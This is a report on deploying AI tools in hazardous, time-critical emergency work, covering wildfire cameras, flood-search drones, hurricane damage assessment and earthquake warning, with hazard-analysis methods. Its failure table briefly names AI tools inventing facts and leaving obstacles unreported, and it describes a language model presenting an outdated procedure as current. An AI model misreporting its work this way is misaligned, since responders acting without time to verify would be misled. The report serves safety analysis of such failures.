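# Using AI Tools Safely in Hazardous, Time-Critical Field Work

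## The setting and the tools in use

Fire services, search teams, medics and emergency managers increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) close to the scene of a disaster. Some systems search camera pictures for smoke or drone footage for people, while others forecast where a fire will spread or answer questions in ordinary language. A *field tool* is an AI system whose output people act on at or near the scene of a hazard. The term excludes other emergency management uses covered in SAPEA's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025), a review for the European Commission, such as designing training scenarios and scheduling debris removal. Planners can usually check that sort of work at a desk before anyone relies on it, but a crew on a fire line mostly cannot check a field tool's output before acting on it.

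### What sets the field apart

Four properties make a field setting hazardous and time-critical. Harm is severe and often irreversible. The team must decide in less time than verification takes. Inputs and communications degrade, often because of the event the team is responding to. People also die when the team does nothing.

Other kinds of work share some of these properties. A misread scan can kill a hospital patient, but a second radiologist usually has time to check it. A trading program must act within milliseconds, but it risks only money. In a flood search, the only way to verify a possible sighting may be to send a boat, which is the decision the sighting was supposed to inform. Inputs can also be degraded. *What deploying AI in humanitarian response teaches us in practice* (Utkar, 2026) describes wildfires that damage power lines and communication networks, and systems that work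 in a controlled pilot but then struggle where connectivity is poor. Utkar writes for Omdena, a company involved in such projects, which makes the admission somewhat more credible.

The harm from doing nothing is clearest in medicine. In *When a Catastrophe Is Too Big or Dangerous* (Tucker, 2026), Derek Paley, who leads a University of Maryland team that builds casualty-finding robots, says that some patients survive only if a medic reaches them within ten minutes.

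The ordinary rule "if in doubt, switch it off" suits a power saw, because a stopped saw hurts nobody, but in a rescue, switching off a tool can also cause harm. In an invented example, a river floods a town in the late afternoon and leaves twenty people on roofs and in trees. The rescue team has two boats and a drone, and an AI person detector searches the drone's pictures. Without the detector, the team would find twelve people before dark. If the detector works as hoped, the team finds fifteen, so switching it off on a vague doubt means finding three fewer. But if floating debris triggers so many detections that the boats waste an hour on them, the team may find only ten, two fewer than without the detector. A commander who doubts the detector therefore can't decide whether to switch it off without some idea of how well the team would do on its own.

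### From sensor to action

A rescue involves a sensor, a model, an operator, a commander and a crew, in that order, and delay or error can enter at each step. In the flood, the drone's camera takes pictures and the detector marks possible people in them. The drone's operator reviews the marked pictures and discards some. The commander then decides where to send the boats, and the crews take them there.

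The most common problem with sensors is that they never capture the target. *Rapid drone-based wildfire detection at a fraction of current prevention spending* (2026) estimates that California's network of smoke cameras could have covered 49.8% of 817 fires that started in 2024 if each camera had a range of 10 km, and 92.8% at 32 km. Both figures are upper bounds because the calculation counts every fire within a camera's radius as covered. Satellites cover more ground, but some deliver their data late or at too coarse a resolution, according to *Wildfire Management* (2025), testimony from GAO, the US Congress's audit office.

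The model also makes errors. In *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026), two small detectors raised false alarms for a forest in fog, clouds over mountains and a warm wall lamp in a bedroom. The researchers had set the alarm threshold to catch 95% of all images containing fire or smoke, but the detectors caught only 91 to 92% of the images with smoke alone. Even this small shortfall matters, because faint smoke is often the first sign of a fire.

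An operator can misread a correct output or take too long over it. The commander has to supply information the model lacks. In *AI's growing role in wildfire response* (Falconer, 2026), Jason Fallon, an intelligence chief at the US Wildland Fire Service, gives the example of residents at the end of a road who have no cars and will need help to evacuate. A model has that information only if someone enters it. The crew then has to reach the residents, whatever the weather.

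In the United States, the commander's end of the chain follows the Incident Command System. According to *The Incident Command System*, a course page from FEMA, the federal emergency agency, this system gives every agency at an incident the same organisational structure. One incident commander oversees four functions: operations, planning, logistics, and finance and administration. Each person reports to a single supervisor to prevent conflicting instructions, a principle that FEMA's *NIMS Management Characteristic* calls unity of command. If a drone operator radios detections straight to a boat crew, the crew in effect has a second supervisor.

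### Basic terms

The *baseline* is what the team would do without the tool, and how well it would do it. In the flood, the baseline is twelve people out of twenty. The *fallback* is the method the team switches to when it stops using the tool. The fallback can be worse than the baseline, because a team that has relied on the detector for an hour may no longer have anyone posted to watch the water.

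A *miss* is a failure to report something that is there, and a *false alarm* is a report of something that is not there. Changes that reduce one often increase the other. For example, *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) added filters for colour, size and confidence to a fire and smoke detector and ran it on 4,306 still images. The filters cut false alarms from 19.4% to 8.9% of the harmless images, but they also cut detection from 89.7% to 53.6% of the fire and smoke images. That is about 210 fewer false alarms and about 830 more misses.

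The developers had designed those filters for video, to be followed by a second check that a detection persists over time. With that check in place, the system still caught 23 of 24 clips showing fire or smoke, and false alarms fell from 52% of the harmless clips to 4%. A tool can therefore sometimes avoid the trade-off between missed fires and false alarms by waiting for more evidence, but in time-critical work the delay can cause harm.

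A *silent failure* gives the user no sign that anything is wrong. Checking a false alarm usually exposes it, but most misses go unnoticed because an empty screen looks the same whether the street is empty or the detector has failed. Utkar reports a version of this in crisis forecasting, where regions with patchy data, including several of the most vulnerable, sometimes received lower risk scores than conditions on the ground warranted.

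### Smoke-detecting cameras

Cameras that look for wildfire smoke are among the most widely deployed field tools. California's network, ALERTCalifornia, has more than 1,200 of them on peaks and towers. Rogers describes how they work in *Over 1,000 AI cameras help spot Calif. wildfires*. Each camera turns full circle every two minutes and takes twelve photographs per turn. Software scans the pictures for smoke and alerts a dispatch centre, where people verify each alert before any fire engine leaves. One alert came at 2:33 on a July morning, for a fire near Auburn that nobody had phoned in. Crews put it out before it spread beyond a patch 30 feet square.

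Arizona's largest utility, Arizona Public Service, runs a similar system. A meteorologist at the utility said in an Associated Press story carried by WTOP that the system detects fires an average of about 45 minutes before the first emergency call. This figure comes from a customer and presumably leaves out fires the cameras missed. Pano AI, which supplies the utility, charges around $50,000 a year per camera and says its technology detected 725 wildfires in the United States in 2025. Its software once mistook a snow blower on a Colorado mountain for smoke, but the company's chief executive said in KBIA's *AI is watching for wildfire across the drought-stricken West* (2026) that a person reviews every alert before it goes out.

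Rogers has the most useful counts of what the cameras add to the baseline, which is mostly people reporting fires by phone. In 2024 there were 7,553 wildfires in the area that Cal Fire, the state fire agency, protects. The cameras picked up 1,668 of them, or 22%, and detected 636, or 8% of all the fires, before the first emergency call. Not all the other fires should count as misses, because a camera can't see into the bottom of a canyon and people in towns phone within minutes. The cameras help mainly in remote country and at night.

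Later figures are harder to use. Phillip SeLegue, Cal Fire's intelligence chief, told KBIA that in 2025 the cameras detected 915 fires before the public reported them. A release from the camera maker Axis, carried by SecurityInfoWatch, quotes him as saying that the system gave alerts for 3,600 fires that year, more than half of them before any call. That would be over 1,800. The two counts may measure different things, but neither is defined, so a buyer who wants to know what the cameras add would have to ask.

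### Forecasts, drones, robots and language models

Forecasting tools come into use once there is a fire or storm to follow. SAPEA classes weather forecasting as an established use of AI, and forecasters now run AI models for hurricanes too. Firehouse's *FireFusion 2025* (2025) describes how Cal Fire forecasts the spread of wildfires. Satellite data yield an outline of the fire as often as every ten minutes, at a resolution of about 400 metres. Each new outline automatically starts a forecast of the fire's spread, which is sent to the computers that help to route crews. This saves time, but an error in the outline can reach both the forecast and the routing computers before a person looks at it.

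Drone image analysis is used for both searches and damage surveys, such as those after the 2024 hurricanes in the United States. *Червен пиксел в снега* ("Red pixel in the snow"), an article in the Bulgarian newspaper Trud, describes how it helped find Nicola Ivaldo, a climber who vanished in the Italian Alps in September 2024. More than fifty rescuers had searched for nearly a week without success. In July 2025, drones took over 2,600 photographs of 183 hectares in five hours, and software picked out a red helmet among other possible objects. The software took hours to do what would have taken people far longer, but bad weather delayed the check on the ground, and the team reached the body three days later. This was a recovery, so the delay did not put a life at risk. Trud also mentions that the Polish program SARUAV helped rescue a 65-year-old man in 2021. Rescuers still have to sort the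 results, since such software also flags rocks and litter.

Casualty-finding robots also assess the people they find. Paley's team, RoboScout, which won the US defence research agency's Triage Challenge in November 2026, uses drones for open ground and four-legged robots for buildings, cellars and vehicles. According to Infobae's *Un equipo universitario ganó USD 1,5 millones con perros robot y drones* (2026), a robot films a casualty's forehead and cheeks, and software works out the pulse from the slight changes in skin colour that each heartbeat causes. A 3D camera measures breathing from chest movement. Medics get the locations and readings on phones and tablets. In the drill that Tucker watched, the tablets depended on WiFi, which may well fail in a real disaster.

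General-purpose language models, the technology behind chatbots, are the newest of these tools. California launched a chatbot in 2025 that offers wildfire information in 70 languages, and the US Forest Service has begun to test generative tools for operations. In *AI4Fire*, Zhao, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested six such models, among them Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, on five wildfire tasks. When shown single camera frames, the models found the smoke in 51 to 64% of the frames that contained it. None predicted the number of personnel on a fire the next day better than a rule that assumed no change. The models correctly answered at most 16% of questions about past fires from memory, but at least 88% when they could query the database of records. Zhao and colleagues gave the models no worked examples and did not adjust their reasoning settings, so other set-ups might score higher. Still,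 the gap between tasks is wide enough that a model's good results in looking up records are no reason to trust it to detect smoke.

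## Defining the tool's job, its limits and its hazards

A model can be good at looking up fire records and bad at spotting smoke, so a team should approve an AI tool only for a specific job under stated conditions. Engineers call the written argument for such an approval a safety case, and *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) confines it to "a given application in a given operating environment". Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, likewise hold that a claim of reliability is meaningful only with a definition of failure, the conditions of use, and evidence. The evidence has to come from tests, but the team can describe the job, the conditions of use and what counts as failure on one page. It should write that page first, because testers need it to tell a pass from a fail.

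### The flood search

From here on, the flood example is more detailed, and new invented numbers replace the earlier ones. Six hours of daylight remain. The commander has chosen priority blocks where people probably stayed behind. Ground crews can search all of these blocks by hand in four hours. The commander also has one drone team with the AI person detector.

The crews have six hours of light and need four to search, which leaves two hours to spare. If they wait for the drone's results, they must set out by the end of the second hour or leave blocks unsearched at dark. If they set out at once, they can lose up to two hours to false alarms and still finish before dark.

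### The job on one page

The page starts from the commander's decision about which block each crew searches next. A detection can inform that decision by moving a block up the list. A goal such as "find survivors" is too broad a starting point, because almost any output could seem to serve it.

| Entry | Flood search (invented) |
|---|---|
| Decision | Which priority block each ground crew searches next |
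| Who decides | The search commander; the drone operator reports to the commander, never straight to a crew |
| What the detector may do | Mark possible people for the operator to review |
| What it may not do | Clear a block; a block without marks stays on the list |
| Baseline | Crews search every priority block in four hours; nobody has measured what share of people they find |
| Deadline | A reviewed mark reaches the commander within ten minutes; crews lose no more than two hours in all |
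| Operating envelope | Daylight, no heavy rain, wind below 8 m/s, drone at 40 to 60 m, live picture link |
| Outside the envelope | People under branches or mostly under water |
| What counts as failure | A miss, a false alarm, or a correct mark that arrives too late to use |
| Version | Software version, camera and date |

The line about clearing blocks probably does the most for safety. As long as the team follows it, a miss by the detector delays a rescue but doesn't take anyone off the search list. The baseline line is incomplete because the team knows how long its crews take but not how many people they walk past. It needs an exercise to measure that, or at least an honest estimate, before it can judge whether the detector helps.

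The *operating envelope* is the set of conditions in which tests have shown the tool to work. In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) looked for the limits of one by training a simulated delivery drone to steer itself around trees and then testing it in stronger winds. The drone got past the obstacle in every run in still air, in 95% of runs at 4.5 m/s and in 55% at 9 m/s. They judged it safe to deploy in winds up to 4.5 m/s, provided the obstacles did not vary in size.

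That limit is usable but generous. The wind tests seem to have had about twenty runs per setting, and one failure in twenty is compatible with a true failure rate of about one in four. Even in still air, some runs counted as successes although the drone came closer to the tree than the required 25 cm. Counting those near passes as failures would have produced a smaller envelope.

The drone operator must also be able to check each condition on the spot. An operator can read a wind gauge but can't tell whether today's pictures "resemble the training data", so a limit worded that way can't be applied in the field. The version line is included because evidence goes out of date. Pan and colleagues recommend that the team retest the affected parts whenever the model or the workflow changes, and an overnight software update counts as a change.

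### Four levels of authority

The same detector can have very different amounts of control over the search. At the lowest level, it adds information, such as marking a shape on a roof for people to interpret. At the second level, it ranks options, for instance by listing blocks by how likely they are to hold survivors. At the third level, it recommends an action, such as sending the second crew to the school. At the highest level, it acts without anyone's approval, as when the drone leaves its search pattern to circle a possible person.

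The model's error rate may be the same at all four levels of authority. Pan and colleagues approximate risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its expected severity, and greater authority mostly raises the severity, because fewer people can stop an error before it takes effect. The tool also has to be right about more things. Marking a roof requires it to recognise a person, while ranking the blocks requires it to compare them fairly, including those it photographed through glare. Glare can hide people, so an occupied block can score as low as an empty one. A sound recommendation also depends on facts the model may lack, such as how deep the water is and which crew is exhausted.

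When a tool acts, its limits have to be enforced from outside it. Pan and colleagues suggest describing an AI agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, while restricting its permissions like those of an untrusted computer account. For the drone, that could mean a boundary in the flight controller that the detection software cannot change.

Staying at the bottom level is not necessarily safest, because information takes time to digest. A commander with ten minutes may do worse with forty marked pictures than with a list of three blocks. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of decision support in medical emergencies, cites earlier work in which some intensive care and emergency physicians preferred a synthesis of the information to risk scores that could challenge their authority, but their preference is not evidence of better outcomes.

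There is little direct evidence on how commanders use such lists. *Structured AI Decision-Making in Disaster Management* (Dcruz, Zolotas and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which one model scores each option and a separate decision-maker chooses among them or requests more data. The automated decision-maker was 38.93% more accurate than human operators with disaster experience, but the humans worked without the scores, so the comparison doesn't show how accurately a person would choose with a ranked list.

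### When advice becomes control

An advisory tool leaves the decision to a person only if that person has time to disagree with it. Suppose the detector marks six pictures a minute and the operator needs twenty seconds to judge each one. The operator clears three a minute, so after ten minutes thirty are waiting. A new mark then waits another ten minutes for review, which uses up the whole deadline. The operator will either fall further behind or start approving marks at a glance. If the operator approves at a glance, the detector in effect determines where the crews go. It also determines which pictures go unseen, since an operator with a backlog won't open the unmarked ones.

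Accepting a recommendation is also quicker than overruling it, because the commander can accept it with one word on the radio but needs a reason and an alternative to overrule it.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reached a similar view in medicine. US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device, and one test is whether clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports the FDA's position that clinicians may be unable to do this when a decision is time-critical. The National Law Review adds that the agency will also consider how automated the software is. The FDA has not defined "time-critical", but a field team can apply the idea by timing how long it takes to check an output. If nobody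 can finish the check before the deadline, the team should treat the tool as one that acts rather than advises, regardless of how the vendor describes it.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

Once the team has defined the tool's job, it can look for ways that job might go wrong. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts ask how each part of a system, or each step of a process, could fail. *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) sets out the usual procedure. For each failure mode, the analysts write down its effect, its cause and how people would detect it. They score severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10, multiply the three scores to get a *risk priority number*, and work first on the failure modes with the highest numbers.

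In the flood, glare that hides a person might score 9 for severity, 5 for likelihood and 9 for difficulty of detection, for a product of 405. Debris that the detector marks as a person might score 4, 8 and 2, for a product of 64. The silent failure rightly ranks far higher. But multiplying the scores can also give a deadly failure a low rank. A drone that falls on a crew might score 10, 1 and 4, for a product of 40, which ranks below the debris. It makes sense to review every failure that could kill, whatever its product.

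In *Re-evaluation of the prospective risk analysis*, Wegener, Käthner and colleagues (2024) compared the risks they had predicted for a new radiotherapy machine with a year of experience at their hospital in Würzburg. The machine's software redraws the treatment plan while the patient lies on the table, so the staff, like a drone operator, must check an AI's output under time pressure. Before the first treatment they listed 122 failure modes. Over the next year they logged 126 irregularities, 66 of them in treatments that used this replanning, most of which routine checks caught. They had anticipated many of the problems but not all. In one unforeseen case, the area to be treated fitted the radiation field at planning but not on the day, and the machine had no way to add a second field, which shows that a job can move outside a tool's limits after work has begun.

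The repeat analysis also found risks that the clinic's improvements had created. Two of them, both in steps for recording treatments, ranked second and sixth on the new list. A team that adds a safeguard therefore needs to analyse the safeguard as well.

### System-theoretic process analysis

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), developed by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, starts from the losses to prevent rather than from the system's parts. Analysts draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback comes back. They then list the *control actions*, the commands and decisions by which one part directs another. For each one, they ask when it would be unsafe to give it, withhold it, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, stop it too soon or continue it too long. They then work out how each unsafe action could come about and write a rule to prevent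 it. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) gives an example for machine-learning software: the system must not produce faulty information, or must warn the user if it does.

Senczyszyn and colleagues treated obstacle avoidance as the simulated drone's control action. They considered it unsafe if the drone failed to swerve, swerved when nothing was there, or swerved too late or too weakly. Most of the failures in wind came from swerving by the wrong amount. They had to run the drone to learn this, because nobody can predict a neural network's likely mistakes from a diagram.

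People issue control actions too. In *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* (2026), Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp analysed an AI that only advises a clinician on a diagnosis. They treated the clinician's check of the output as a control action, and their twelve unsafe actions include failing to check the output properly and disregarding the AI altogether. The method therefore covers cases where nobody has time to question the AI's advice.

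In *Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system*, Foote, McClatchy and colleagues (2025) applied STPA at a Boston hospital to the same type of machine as the one in Würzburg. They found 119 control actions and 496 ways for them to be unsafe, most of which arose between staff and software rather than from a system failure. Of the causes they listed, 20.1% were distraction or omission and 17.2% were rushing. These percentages are shares of the causes the analysts thought plausible, not of observed errors, so a team can use them to decide where to look for problems but not to estimate error rates.

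### What each method misses

STPA can expose hazards that arise even when every part works. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model that presents it as current and a technician who follows it. No component seems to have failed, so an analyst who examines each part separately could miss the hazard. When Rismani and colleagues applied both methods to one image-generating product, they found 22 problems with each method in the preparation of training data. Only STPA revealed failures between teams, such as one group sending its filtering requirements too late for another to use.

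FMEA finds human errors when analysts list human steps, although some advocates of STPA describe FMEA as a method for component failures that is poorly suited to human error. *Failure modes and effects analysis for clinical implementation of online adaptive radiotherapy* (Balaji, Wegener and colleagues, 2026) pooled eleven FMEA studies with 300 failure modes, and human and process factors were the largest group, with 144. Methods other than STPA can also find timing problems. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) examined a robot that holds patients in position for a breast scan. The study combined STPA with a checklist method whose prompts include "early" and "late", and the checklist alone found many mistimed steps.

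STPA also has gaps. It does not rank hazards, and as *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy* points out, it is a hazard analysis and not a risk assessment. It also covers only what analysts include in their diagram. Hagiwara and colleagues left out data quality and algorithm failures, so their analysis could not have identified a blurred image as a problem, whereas an FMEA would list the camera and the model separately.

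The difference between the two hospitals' results may come entirely from their methods. Foote and colleagues in Boston kept revising their analysis during the first year of treatments, and they report no unsafe action outside their list in more than 600 sessions. The Würzburg team fixed its list before treatments began, then set out to log every irregularity, and found several problems in 400 sessions that were not on the list.

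Both methods take time. Wegener and colleagues estimate their repeat analysis at about 100 staff hours, plus roughly as many again for preparation. The Boston team met monthly for a year. Smaller efforts can still be useful. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) cites a Google pilot in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects behind at least four major incidents. Those incidents had already happened, and explaining past incidents is easier than foreseeing new ones. Rismani and colleagues advise starting STPA first, because it is harder to change how a system's parts interact than to change a part. A rescue team with one free afternoon could analyse the few control actions that might lead to a death, then use FMEA on the equipment those actions depend on.

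### Both methods on the flood search

The STPA rows below all concern one control action, the commander sending a crew to a mark.

| Method | Part or type of error | What goes wrong | Change to the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMEA | Camera | Glare hides a person, and the screen looks normal | Photograph each block from two directions |
| FMEA | Detector | It marks floating debris, and a crew wastes a trip | Operator checks a second picture before reporting |
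| FMEA | Picture link | The picture freezes on an empty street | Put a running clock on the screen |
| STPA | Given when unsafe | The crew leaves a block half searched, and nobody returns | Block stays "unsearched" until a crew finishes it |
| STPA | Withheld | After several false alarms, the commander ignores a real person | Operator sends the picture along with the report |
| STPA | Mistimed | The mark arrives after the crew has passed the block | Drone works ahead of the crews |
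| STPA | Held too long | The commander keeps following marks after heavy rain begins | Drone operator may stop the detector |

The last row shows that the one-page definition gives nobody the authority to stop using the detector when heavy rain takes it outside its envelope. The drone operator will notice the rain first. An FMEA of the detector might well include rain as a cause of misses, but it would be less likely to show that the person who sees the rain is not the person who can act on it. The team should add a line to the page naming who may stop the detector.

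The diagram of who controls whom also shows how the rule about clearing blocks might fail. With an hour of light left and a third of the blocks unsearched, the commander will be tempted to skip those without marks, which would in effect let the detector clear them. This can happen even if all the equipment works. To guard against it, the commander can decide beforehand which blocks to give up first if the light runs out, without considering the absence of marks.

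## How AI tools fail in the field

The hospital staff in Würzburg listed 122 ways their machine could fail and still missed some, so a rescue team shouldn't rely only on the failures it can imagine. It can also learn from those that other people have recorded. The table lists nine kinds of failure, each with a warning sign and what to do first. The mechanisms and cases follow.

| Failure mode | Sign | First countermeasure |
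|---|---|---|
| Picture too coarse for the model | The image file is far smaller than usual | Check the centimetres per pixel before every run; reject anything outside the tested range |
| Map and picture out of line | Building outlines lie beside the roofs | Lay the outlines over the picture and move them before running the model |
| Answer too late | The picture behind the answer is older than the deadline allows | Run the model on a computer beside the drone |
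| Output nobody can open | The recipient asks for another format, or never replies | Open a sample file on the recipient's own computer beforehand |
| Extreme event underestimated | The estimate rises with each update, or readings exceed all past records | Warn people at a lower threshold |
| False alarm from bad sensor data | All the reports come through one link, and nearby sensors are quiet | Count sensors that share a link as one |
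| Hazard or stage the tool handles badly | Often none | Look up the test score for that hazard and stage |
| Invented fact | No record stands behind the answer | Open the record before acting |
| Unreported obstacle | The report covers fewer items than went in | Compare the two counts |

### Damage assessment after two hurricanes

Hurricanes Debby and Helene struck Florida in August and September 2024. After each storm, state drone crews photographed damaged areas, and researchers at Texas A&M University ran the photographs through a model that grades damage to buildings. Manzini, Perali and colleagues (2025) know of no earlier case in which emergency managers used such a system with drone pictures during a response. Their paper, *Challenges and Research Directions from the Operational Use of a Machine Learning Damage Assessment System*, records what went wrong and does not try to measure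 accuracy.

A crew flew the drone, and mapping software stitched its photographs into one large image in which every pixel has a latitude and longitude. The researchers added building outlines from an existing map, and the model gave each building a damage label. Other software turned the labels into maps and tables. The researchers inspected all the output before sending any of it to emergency managers.

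*Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* (Manzini, Perali and Murphy, 2025) describes a damage-assessment model trained on 17,624 labelled buildings from six disasters and tested on 4,092 buildings from four others, including a wildfire and a tornado outbreak. Testing on disasters left out of training is harder and more realistic, because the next disaster will also be new to the model. The model achieved a *macro F1* of 0.554, against 0.175 for random labels.

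To calculate macro F1, researchers first find the precision and recall for each damage class. Precision is the share of buildings given a label that belong in that class, and recall is the share of buildings in the class that receive the label. If 60 buildings are destroyed and the model labels 50 as destroyed, 30 of them correctly, precision is 0.6 and recall is 0.5. F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), or about 0.55 in this example. Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for all five classes.

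Rare classes count as much as common ones in the score of 0.554, so it isn't the share of buildings the model labelled correctly. A model that called every building undamaged could score at most 0.2, even in a town where nearly every building was undamaged. The correct answers in the test came from people looking at the same aerial pictures, and Manzini, Perali and Murphy acknowledge that such labels don't always match what inspectors find on the ground.

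The model assessed 415 buildings in about 18 minutes across the two hurricanes, 222 after Debby and 193 after Helene. The earlier paper gives no total, but it lists the size of each image file. The 193 buildings came from 7.025 GB of imagery, which is exactly the sum of the files from Mayo, an inland town, and Dekle Beach, on the coast. The researchers withheld the Dekle Beach output as invalid, so the 415 evidently include buildings whose labels no emergency manager received during the response. At Dekle Beach, 46 building outlines were corrected. If those were all the buildings assessed there, at most 369 of the 415 had labels that anyone could use. The total also leaves out Pennsylvania, where the team ran the model on pictures from a crewed aircraft.

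### Pictures too coarse for the model

The images from the two storms ranged from 1.65 to 25.3 cm per pixel. A person 1.7 m tall lying on a roof would be about 100 pixels long at the finest resolution and about seven at the coarsest. The difference arose mainly because the crew at Dekle Beach shrank the image to get it to emergency managers sooner over a poor connection. This made it far coarser than the pictures the model was trained on.

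The model still gave each building a label. Only people who knew the system could tell that the labels were worthless, and a county office with the same software might well have used them. A shrunken picture often looks fine on a phone or other small screen, so most users won't notice the failure.

After the field crews went home, the researchers obtained the full-resolution images and reran the model. The label changed for 82.6% of the buildings, which matches 38 out of 46.

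Manzini and colleagues compared two runs of the model with each other, not with the true state of the buildings, so this disagreement is not an error rate. But when two runs give a building different labels, at least one of them is wrong. The runs disagreed about 38 of the 46 buildings, so together they made at least 38 mistakes, and the worse run was wrong about at least 19 buildings. The comparison gives no useful upper limit, because both runs could also be wrong about the eight buildings on which they agreed. The full-resolution run was probably the better one, but the comparison doesn't show how good it was.

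Enlarging a shrunken picture doesn't restore the lost detail. It is safer to have the software check each image's scale and reject any outside the range used in testing. In the flood search, the one-page definition limits the drone's height to 40–60 m, which would control the scale if the video link always sent full-size images. But many video links reduce quality when the signal weakens, so the definition also needs a minimum resolution.

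### Maps that don't line up

The damage model located each building using outlines drawn before the storm. Stitched drone images are often slightly out of place, by different amounts in different parts of the image, so an outline may cover half a roof and half a garden, and the model then grades both. In one example from Tioga County, Pennsylvania, moving the outlines changed the labels of six of seven buildings.

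At Dekle Beach, the researchers made 13 adjustments by hand to bring 46 building outlines into place. They ran the model with the outlines before and after correction, and 39.1% of the labels differed, which matches 18 of the 46 buildings. In the later paper, Manzini and colleagues write that misalignment degraded performance "by at least 39.1%". In percentage points of accuracy, however, 39.1 is the maximum possible loss, because a label that didn't change can't have become less accurate. Accuracy fell by that much only if all 18 buildings had the right label after correction and the wrong one before.

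The test results are a better guide to the usual effect because they include reference labels. With uncorrected outlines, macro F1 fell slightly across 4,092 buildings, from 0.554 to 0.524. However, outlines can be badly off in a few places without changing the overall score much.

Anyone can spot the problem by laying the outlines over the picture, but correcting it takes people's time when the team has least to spare. Similarly, in the flood search, the detector may find a person correctly, but if the drone's recorded position is 20 m out, the mark appears on the neighbour's roof. Sending the picture with the coordinates lets the boat crew look for the right house.

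### Answers that arrive too late or won't open

The model took 18 minutes, a small part of the delay. In every case, the researchers waited about a day between learning that a crew had collected images and having them ready to process. Crews relied on satellite internet and a mobile network for emergency services, and other work on those links took priority. Once during Helene, someone carried the finished image to emergency managers by hand, so the researchers could not run the model on it until the field crews had left. The researchers received the 456 GB from Pennsylvania through a web browser, one download at a time.

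The crew at Dekle Beach tried to solve this problem by shrinking the images, but the researchers couldn't use the resulting labels. Sending large files faster isn't always possible. Manzini's team quickly overwhelmed its satellite link during Hurricane Ian, according to Data-Smart City Solutions' *How AI Helps Cities Manage Disaster Response Data*. The remaining option is to run the model where the images are and send out only the labels, which take up very little space. Manzini and Gottron, in *AI Decision Support for Rapid Post-Disaster Damage Assessment*, say the system now runs on an ordinary laptop without a connection and produces predictions in under ten minutes. Mapping software presumably still has to stitch the photographs first, so a buyer should time the whole process from the drone's landing to a readable result.

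Emergency managers may care more about delay than accuracy. In planning exercises in Florida, Manzini found them willing to work with 50% accuracy if the results came within a day. That trade-off is reasonable for deciding which district to inspect first, but not for deciding whether anyone is on a particular roof.

Some results arrived in time but in a form the recipients couldn't use. During Debby, the researchers sent files for digital mapping software. One emergency operations centre had only one mapping specialist, who was soon overloaded, and few others could understand the files. For Helene, the researchers added spreadsheets and PDFs with street addresses. The fix was simple, but they didn't learn that they needed it until a real storm. A team can avoid this by sending a sample file before storm season and asking the recipient to find one address in it.

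### Underestimating the largest earthquakes

Earthquake warning is an extreme case of having to decide on incomplete evidence. An earthquake sends out fast, weak waves followed by slower, more destructive ones. *Android Earthquake Alerts* (Stogaitis, 2025) describes how Google uses the motion sensors in phones to detect the fast waves. A server combines signals from many phones, estimates the earthquake's location and magnitude, and warns people the slower waves have not yet reached. Waiting for more data improves the estimate but leaves people less time to act.

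On 6 February 2023, a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck southern Türkiye at 4:17 a.m. Google's earthquake alert system estimated its magnitude at 4.5 to 4.9. Each whole step in magnitude means about 32 times as much energy, so the system underestimated the energy released by a factor of more than 20,000. According to the BBC's *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity*, the system sent its loudest alert to only 469 of the ten million people it could have reached. About half a million received a quieter notice that doesn't override a phone's "do not disturb" setting, while most people were asleep. The system sent 8,158 loud alerts for a second large earthquake that day. The two earthquakes killed more than 55,000 people, though nobody can say how many a warning of up to 35 seconds would have saved.

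Google's researchers blamed limitations in the detection algorithms. Marcou, Lux and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring end-to-end earthquake early warning performance in large earthquakes*, show one way such limitations arise. They replayed recordings of the same earthquake through EPIC, an algorithm used in the United States that estimates magnitude from at most four seconds of data at each station. The fault broke along more than 300 km, beginning with a smaller rupture of about magnitude 6.8. EPIC tracked that first rupture well, peaking at 6.7, but its window was too short to capture the rest of the earthquake. Another method with a longer window took 40 seconds from the start of the earthquake to reach 7.5.

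EPIC uses a different algorithm from Google's, and its first estimate, 5.6, was already higher than Google's, so a short window may explain only part of Google's error. The phones probably weren't the obstacle. *Smartphones enabled up to 58 s strong-shaking warning* describes a much smaller phone network that detected the same earthquake in 12.1 seconds using signals from 20 phones.

Ordinary performance figures would not have revealed the weakness. *Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 312 detected earthquakes a month over three years, more than 11,000 in all. Nearly all were far smaller than magnitude 7.8, and one or two disasters among so many barely change a median error. A low rate of false alarms is not reassuring either. According to *Las alertas de Google ofrecen advertencias de terremotos rápidas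 y baratas* ("Google's alerts offer fast, cheap earthquake warnings"), a news story on an Argentine university's site, only three of the 1,279 events that triggered alerts were false.

For some time, Google's public statements didn't reveal that its earthquake warning system had failed in Türkiye in February 2023. The company told the BBC that year that the system had "performed well", and the details came out more than two years after the earthquake. The blog post by Stogaitis lists a magnitude 7.8 among the earthquakes the system has detected and describes three successes in detail, but it doesn't mention the failure. In a strict sense, the system did detect the Türkiye earthquake. A buyer should therefore ask how many people received the right warning in the largest events, as well as how many events the system detected.

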